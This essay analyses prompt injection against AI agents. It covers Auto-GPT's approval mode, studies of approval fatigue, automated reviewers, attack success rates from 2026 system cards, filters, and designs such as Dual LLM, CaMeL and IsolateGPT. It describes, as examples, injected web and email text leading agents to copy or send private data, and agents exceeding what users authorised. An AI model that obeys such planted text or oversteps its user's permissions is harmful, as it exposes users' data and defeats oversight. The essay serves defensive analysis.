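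Nakajima's article *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications* had a section on key risks, which included breaches of privacy and security. He also warned that running BabyAGI continuously could lead to high charges from OpenAI.

The most prominent warning was Auto-GPT's notice that its continuous mode was "potentially dangerous" and not recommended, because the agent might run forever or "carry out actions you would not usually authorize." The project, now spelled AutoGPT, still has this notice in its documentation.

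But the notice also implies a safety claim about the ordinary mode. If turning approval off is dangerous because the agent will do things the user would have refused, then leaving it on should prevent them.

### The approval argument

Approval protects the user if four things are true of every command:

1. The user sees the command before the program runs it.
2. The user understands what the command will do.
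3. The user has enough time and attention to refuse it.
4. The description on the screen is true.

Suppose the café owner's report takes 40 steps, and the owner approves them ten at a time. At each of the four approvals, the screen can show only the next command, because GPT-4 chooses each later command after receiving the result of the one before. The owner therefore sees four commands in advance and approves the other 36 unseen. If Auto-GPT opens a hostile page at step 13, the remaining seven commands in that batch run on an approval given before the page loaded. The owner could watch the commands run and stop the program, but would have to notice the problem in time.

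Approving commands one at a time solves this problem, but the owner still has to understand each command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems with agents and found that uninformative approval requests contributed to 31 of them. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

Sometimes a command is dangerous only because of the steps that came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. An injection in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice data into a file. Several steps later, the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so the user can spot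 the problem only by remembering how the agent made the file.

Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. People approved 55% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, which briefly described the next action. The rate fell to 43% when the prompt included the exact details of the command, and to 33% when it also showed the user's original instructions and a full history. A fourth design, which summarized the combined effect of the earlier steps, lowered it to 24%, although its advantage over the full history could be due to chance.

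Decisions also took longer with the full history, at a median of 39 seconds compared with 16 seconds for the conventional prompt. At those speeds, the café owner would need about 26 or 11 minutes to review 40 commands individually, but less than three minutes to approve them in four batches. The study's tasks had at most 12 steps, so the history of a 40-step task would probably take even longer to read. Someone using an agent to save time has an obvious reason to approve commands in batches.

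Finally, human approval assumes that the description shown to the user is true. Much of what Auto-GPT displayed came from a model that had been reading strangers' web pages. Positive Security's *Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container* (June 2023) showed that web content could lead Auto-GPT to run unwanted code despite the approval step, and fixes followed in version 0.4.3. Confirmation outside the chat, as with Zapier's plugin, is less exposed to this problem.

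### Agents that mostly failed

These agents were not very good at their tasks, which is one reason to think people overstated the danger. Auto-GPT's developers warned that it might do badly in complex business situations, and asked anyone who found otherwise to share their results. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that the most immediate risk was accidentally running up a large bill from OpenAI, though he also thought such agents might become hard to control.

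This is a good answer to fears about ChaosGPT, which would have needed extraordinary abilities to do what its creator asked. It is a much weaker answer to prompt injection, because even an incompetent agent can read hostile text. An agent that never finishes the report on paper cups may still open 30 suppliers' websites, and one that keeps repeating the same steps may open more pages than one that succeeds.

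An attacker also needs the agent to complete fewer steps than the user does. If each step independently has a 90% chance of working, the agent has about a 1.5% chance (0.9⁴⁰) of completing 40 steps in a row. An injected instruction that takes two steps, such as reading a file and sending its contents somewhere, has an 81% chance of success once the agent starts to follow it. Real agents can recover from some errors, which narrows this gap.

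The possible harm depended more on what the agent could reach than on how competent it was. An injection into the original BabyAGI could do little except distort its text, but Auto-GPT could run code on a computer that might hold the user's private files. Running Auto-GPT in a virtual machine, as users were advised to do, therefore protected them better than the agent's incompetence did.

### How people review requests

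Many more people have since faced similar requests for approval from coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners about how they respond. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that using agents to work faster defeats the purpose if "every 10 seconds I have to click something."

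People may overestimate their own care, so records of what they approve are more useful than their own accounts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. The company attributed this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention because they have to approve so much. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

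A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful person would approve them too. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Testing whether people are paying attention requires showing them a request they should refuse.

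Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid participants, who thought they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 13.6% of participants refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, a point the café owner would reach during a second 40-step task.

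Anthropic published these results to promote an automated alternative. The testers also had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. Even so, the drop during a session is hard to explain unless repetition made people less careful.

Other studies found that people refused more often. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people using the conventional prompt refused 45% of the unsafe requests. In Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Those who had to decide on every action refused about 60% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task.

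The most likely explanation for these higher figures is that bad requests were common. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were bad, as were seven of the 18 in Yan's, while each of Anthropic's sessions had only one dangerous prompt. Real attacks are rare, so Anthropic's test is probably closer to everyday use in this respect.

Yan's participants did weigh the consequences of each action. In the group that had to decide on every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was traveling. Another group could set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They mostly chose to have the assistant ask them each time, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions it asked about. They saw fewer prompts than the first group, so having less to review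 did not by itself make people stricter.

Users can also supervise an agent by watching it work and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic reasonably suggests that experienced users have switched to this kind of supervision rather than given up oversight.

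Supervision works well when an agent is slowly heading in the wrong direction. It is little help against an injection that sends a file to a stranger in one command, because the user can't take the file back. Supervisors can also miss things. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that people supervising agents on manipulative websites often avoided the manipulation, but focused on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page.

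### Automated approval

AI companies have responded by having other models do much of the reviewing. With OpenAI's automated reviewer, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than in its manual mode. In tests with artificial prompt injections, the reviewer rejected 99.3% of the attempts to steal secrets, upload data or run an attacker's code. Trębacz and colleagues still warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee, because testers found ways to mislead it.

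In August 2026, Anthropic made a similar system, auto mode, the default for most Claude Code subscribers. In the study of 1,053 testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Simon Willison (2026) agreed that this was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he pointed to the 11% it didn't block and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection.

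The new default resembles the continuous mode that Auto-GPT's developers advised against in 2023, except that a second model checks the agent's riskier commands. The benefit of this check depends on how carefully the person would have reviewed those commands. In an earlier test, auto mode missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which Claude went beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their customers rely on.

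## Whether a model can be made to tell instructions from data

The automated reviewers that now check coding agents' commands are also language models, so hostile text may fool them too. If the weakness is inherent in language models, a second model can make successful attacks rarer, but a company would need something other than a model's judgment to promise that none will succeed.

### The argument that the weakness is inherent

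The argument has three premises:

1. Instructions and data reach the model through one channel.
2. The model has to interpret the data as well as the instructions, because it could not do its job otherwise.
3. No known training method guarantees that a model will interpret every text correctly.

Together they imply that nobody can rule out a text that makes the model follow a stranger's instructions. This doesn't mean that such a text always exists, though attackers have kept finding them.

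David C bases a similar conclusion on the fact that a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. That doesn't show that models can't tell instructions from data. A spam filter only does arithmetic on words, yet it separates junk from other mail fairly well. A model can likewise learn to treat a web page differently from its user's request, though it isn't guaranteed to do so every time.

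Each premise is open to an objection. The objection to the first is that developers can label the text. Chat models now receive markers that show where the developer's text ends and the user's begins, and the ASIDE design goes further by giving data different embeddings from instructions. David C mentions work at Microsoft in which marking the data sections of a prompt made injections harder. The labels can be accurate because the program that fetches a web page can record where the text came from. But a label only helps if the model gives it the right weight, which depends on training.

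The second premise is true of an assistant as a whole but not of every model inside it. One model could read the web page while another, which never receives the page's text, chooses the assistant's actions. This works well when the user's request determines the steps in advance, as in "summarize this page and email me the summary," but badly for "do whatever my accountant's email asks," because nobody can plan the steps without reading the email.

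The usual objection to the third premise is that people are imperfect readers too. Office workers fall for fraudulent emails, and companies still let them handle email. The comparison is fair up to a point, but an attacker can privately test thousands of messages on a public model and send only the one that worked, which isn't possible with a human target. Everyone who uses that model may then be vulnerable to the same message.

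Better training also can't supply information that the text lacks. If a thief breaks into a finance director's email account and asks an assistant for the company's draft accounts, the message may be identical to one the director would send. Even an assistant that understood the message perfectly would have to check with someone, and those checks would also delay the director's genuine requests.

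Developers have tried to solve the problem by training models to rank their sources, filtering out attacks, and limiting what an assistant can do once it has read untrusted text. These methods support different kinds of safety claims.

### Training models to rank their sources

In April 2024, *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI) proposed ranking the text a model receives by its source. The developer's instructions came first, then the user's, then anything a tool returned, including web pages. When two conflicted, the model was supposed to follow the higher-ranking one.

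The researchers taught GPT-3.5 this ranking by training it to answer example conversations as if it had never seen the instructions injected into them. For simplicity, they treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as one to ignore. This rule is cautious, but it doesn't suit a user who wants the assistant to follow a recipe it finds online.

The trained model resisted more attacks than before, including some kinds that had not appeared in its training. A result like this shows what share of the tested attacks succeeded, but it can't establish how the model will respond to attacks that nobody has tried.

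OpenAI still reports such rates. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), the company announced on 7 October that its GPT-6 Sol model was 99.99% robust against direct attacks on the instruction hierarchy and 97.13% robust against indirect injection. This means about one direct attack in 10,000 succeeded, compared with one indirect attack in 35. The indirect rate matters more for an assistant that reads web pages.

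### From one attempt to many

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, that chance is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. At GPT-6 Sol's indirect failure rate of 2.87%, it reaches about 50% after 24 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can exaggerate the danger. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that in a test by the security company Gray Swan, strong attacks on this Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts, which is close, but 99% after 100.

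The likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Once an attacker has succeeded in the easy ones, repeated attempts on the hard ones add few successes. Even so, the measured 63% is more than 13 times the rate for a single attempt, so a company that publishes only the single-attempt rate greatly understates how often a determined attacker could succeed.

The attempts can also be spread across many people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models gives the example of one hostile email that is sent to a thousand inboxes and could take over every assistant that summarizes it. These attempts are not independent, because the assistants may all run on the same model. The email may fail or succeed nearly everywhere, depending on how well it is written for that model. An average success rate of 1% could therefore mean ten victims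 per email, or none for most emails and hundreds for a few.

### What Anthropic measured in 2026

The system card, dated 1 September, gives unusually detailed results. Gray Swan ran the first test with 1,804 attacks selected from public competitions because they worked on many models. In the tests of coding and computer use (operating a program through its windows and buttons), an automated attacker called Shade had 200 attempts at each scenario and learned from its failures. The browser test used attacks that professional testers had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

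The table shows the results for Fable 5.1. The last column shows results with added filters that look for injections and, in the browser test, an additional check on the model's actions.

| Test | Size | Successes without injection filters | Successes with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 37 scenarios | 0.1% with one attempt, 1.0% within 15 | Not reported |
| Coding, original attacker | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
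| Coding, stronger attacker | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
| Computer use | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
| Browser | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | None |

The computer-use result can look excellent or mediocre, depending on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. Only two of 2,800 attempts succeeded, but they were in different scenarios, so an attacker with 200 attempts per scenario succeeded in one in seven scenarios.

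It is still a large improvement. In February, VentureBeat reported that attacks on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt in this kind of environment. Within 200 attempts, they succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages correspond to 11 and eight scenarios out of 14, so this was probably a version of the same test. If so, the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded fell from 11 to two in seven months, although the attacker may also have changed.

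The coding results are less encouraging. In February, no attack on Opus 4.6 had succeeded in a coding environment, even after 200 attempts. By September, Gray Swan had trained its attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and at least one of its attacks succeeded in nearly every scenario. The change is clearest for Claude Opus 5, a model from July. When the model used extended reasoning, the original attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and the stronger one in 90.93%.

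In July, Boris Cherny, the Anthropic engineer who created Claude Code, called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" in a post quoted by Willison (2026). The Decoder suggested that the model might have solved injection in browsers, since no attack had worked in 129 test scenarios. Both claims had good evidence for the attacks available at the time. But an attack success rate depends on the attacker as well as the model, and it can rise from 3% to 91% without any change to the model.

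Smaller updates to a test can also change its results. In July, Opus 5's attack success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark was 2.0% within 15 attempts. In September, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, Anthropic reported 4.8%. Anthropic had also begun running the tests with some of its other safety filters turned on, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase.

Anthropic regards the stronger coding attacker as a stress test, not a forecast. Shade trained on the same 40 scenarios it was later tested on, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how a company has set up its assistant. Repeated attempts may also attract attention. These are good reasons not to expect 57% of real attacks to work, but weaker reasons to trust the low rates in the other tests, because a criminal with enough to gain can study a popular product for months.

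### One safeguard that weakened another

The successful attacks in Fable 5.1's coding figures all went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic runs a filter that looks for requests to help with hacking, and Opus 4.8 answers any request the filter flags. In the test with the stronger attacker, the filter flagged about 64% of requests, and Opus 4.8 followed the injected instruction in roughly nine out of ten of them. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

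Fable 5.1 may therefore be much more robust than the 56.87% suggests. But the hacking filter decided which requests each model received, and it probably passed the most dangerous-looking ones to Opus 4.8, so the test doesn't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled those. Users get the combined system, so Fable 5.1's robustness on its own hardly matters to them. The filter, meant to prevent misuse of the model, had made it easier for strangers to use the model against its user. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

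The effect depended on the task. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Opus 4.8 answered 23% of the requests, and attacks rarely succeeded with either model, at about the same rate for both.

### Comparisons between companies

On that benchmark, 1.0% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts. The best model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published this comparison, but Gray Swan ran the tests, in a project that also involved the British and American governments' AI testing institutes.

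Some details of the method could affect the ranking, though they seem unlikely to explain a ninefold gap. Attackers in Gray Swan's competitions tailor their attacks to the models they face, which puts those models at a disadvantage in later tests, so Anthropic left out any model that had been a target. Gray Swan tested Claude without the injection filters that Anthropic's products use, so the results, if anything, understate how well those products resist attacks. It tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may have such filters.

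OpenAI's 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol isn't comparable with the other rates here because it comes from a different test. Comparing rates also requires knowing which attacks were used and how many attempts were made. A model that fails 2.87% of the time against difficult attacks may be safer than one that fails 0.1% of the time against easy ones.

### Filters

A filter can check text before the model acts on it, or check a proposed action before the program carries it out. Anthropic uses both kinds. Its "probes" inspect what a tool returns for anything that looks like an injected instruction, and in auto mode a second filter blocks dangerous tool calls. The company argues that an attacker would have to defeat both filters independently.

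A filter's detection rate depends on the attacks as well as the filter. In the stronger coding test, the probes reduced the share of successful attempts by about 78% for Fable 5.1 and 80% for Opus 5. For Claude Sonnet 5, which resisted this attacker better, they reduced it by only 19%, from 19.47% to 15.76%. This may be because only subtle attacks worked on Sonnet 5, and those were also the hardest for the probes to recognize. If so, the model and the probes tend to fail on the same texts, and multiplying their failure rates would make the combination look safer than it is.

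No attack in the browser test got past both of Anthropic's filters when they were protecting Fable 5.1, which is the best result in the system card. But zero successes in 1,100 attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate of almost 0.3%, even if the attempts were a random sample of what attackers do. The testers had also designed their attacks to fool Opus 4.7, not to evade these filters. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security, citing *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). That paper adapted its attacks to 12 published defenses and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although the defenses' developers had mostly reported rates near zero.

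Simple filters do worse. David C advises against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

Filters also raise false alarms, which can far outnumber real detections when attacks are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight web pages in a million. Suppose a filter catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages. Over a million pages, it would catch about eight injections and flag about 10,000 harmless pages. If an assistant asked its user about every flagged page, it would give more than 1,200 false warnings for each correct one, and the user would soon stop reading them. A developer can make the filter less sensitive, but then it misses more attacks.

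### Limiting what the assistant can do

David C thinks developers should put most of their effort into ordinary software that restricts the assistant's actions, and less into keeping hostile text away from the model. He suggests imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. Injection may give an attacker equivalent access, so a tool too dangerous to give to a stranger needs a restriction that doesn't depend on the model.

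Willison described one way to do this in April 2023, in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants that can resist prompt injection*. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize a web page and email the summary to their sister. One model, which Willison called privileged, receives only the user's request and can use tools. It writes the steps, which are to fetch the page, have it summarized, and send the result. A second, quarantined model reads the page and writes the summary, but has no tools. An ordinary program stores the summary under a label such as "summary 1." The privileged model then tells the program to send "summary 1" to the sister, without reading the summary itself.

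If the page contains an instruction to search the user's email for passwords, the quarantined model may try to follow it but has no access to the email. The privileged model could do the search but never receives the instruction. The sister may still get a strange or misleading summary, since the page's author can influence every word of it. Willison called this design a pretty bad solution because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

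The design is vulnerable when a detail of the action comes from untrusted text. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send a report to the client whose address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, and the quarantined model copies the address from the notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can replace the address with their own, and the assistant will then follow the correct plan but send the report to the attacker.

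*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, closed this gap with a system called CaMeL. Its privileged model writes the plan as a short program. The software that runs this program records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it. Before every tool call, it checks those records against a policy, for example that reports may go only to people who already have access to them. In the example, the software would find that the address came from the notes and that its owner has no access to the report, so it would block the email or ask the user.

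The check is ordinary code, so no wording in the notes can make it allow an exception. Unlike training and filters, it can guarantee that the assistant will not take actions the policy forbids, whatever text it reads. The guarantee assumes that the policy is right and that the software has no faults. It covers only actions, so a hostile page can still cause the assistant to write a false summary.

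CaMeL's defenses made it moderately less useful. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, it completed 77% of tasks with its guarantee in force, compared with 84% for a system without defenses. Someone also has to write the policies, and a policy that often asks the user for approval will cause the same fatigue that made Auto-GPT's confirmations unreliable.

The average also doesn't show which tasks suffer. A fixed plan works when the steps of a request are clear from the start, but an assistant that has to read a message to find out what to do next can't write the whole plan first. Such open-ended tasks are a large part of what people want from an agent.

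Another option is to keep the assistant's tools apart, as Iqbal and colleagues had recommended for ChatGPT's plugins. Some of the same researchers built *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2025), which runs each connected app with its own model and memory. Apps can exchange information only through a central program, with the user's permission. This added less than 30% to the running time for three-quarters of the test requests. Isolation limits how far an attack can spread between apps, but an injection that needs only one app can still work. For instance, separating the email app from the calendar doesn't protect the rest of the mailbox from a hostile email.

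David C recommends a simpler rule, which came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. When a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to those that person would have. An assistant that has read a stranger's email could then do only what the user would let the stranger do, such as suggest a meeting time. It could no longer open other messages or send files.

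Applied strictly, this rule would have stopped Rehberger's theft of an email through Zapier, because the author of a web page has no right to read a visitor's Gmail. But it would also stop an assistant from paying a supplier's invoice it had read, since no supplier should be able to make payments from a customer's account. The user would have to approve the payment, or the assistant would have to pass the amount through a check like CaMeL's.

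### What companies promise now

The leading companies no longer suggest that they have solved the problem. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an unsolved security problem. That December, according to The Decoder, the company acknowledged that it may never fully solve it. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 as its most robust model on Gray Swan's benchmark and gives the rates, so others can test the claim, but it does not say the model is immune.

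Outside researchers still succeed in attacking AI agents. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams did so in four different ways within ten days in July, and that one of the targets was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. These demonstrations are compatible with the low attack success rates in the system cards, since a team needs only one success and doesn't have to report its failures.

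David C, writing for the British government's cyber security agency, tells organizations to be wary of any product that is supposed to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who can explain how theirs reduces it. He also recommends keeping records of what the assistant reads and does, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones may expose the attack. If an organization can't accept the risk that remains, he thinks a language model may be the wrong tool. SQL injection became rare only after a decade of break-ins led to better defaults, and he expects a similar wave of breaches if developers build AI into most applications without planning for prompt injection.

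That warning applies particularly to personal agents such as OpenAI's dots, which can start work unprompted, so an attacker no longer has to wait for the user to ask a question. Suppose such an agent reads one hostile email a day, and each email has a 0.1% chance of success, the success rate of a single attempt against Fable 5.1 on Gray Swan's benchmark. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in a year would be about 31%.

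If the surrounding software enforces the limits users set for their dots, a dot can't send email on its own once its user has turned this off. Users who leave it on, perhaps because they wanted an agent to send email, still depend on the model to identify whose instructions it is following.
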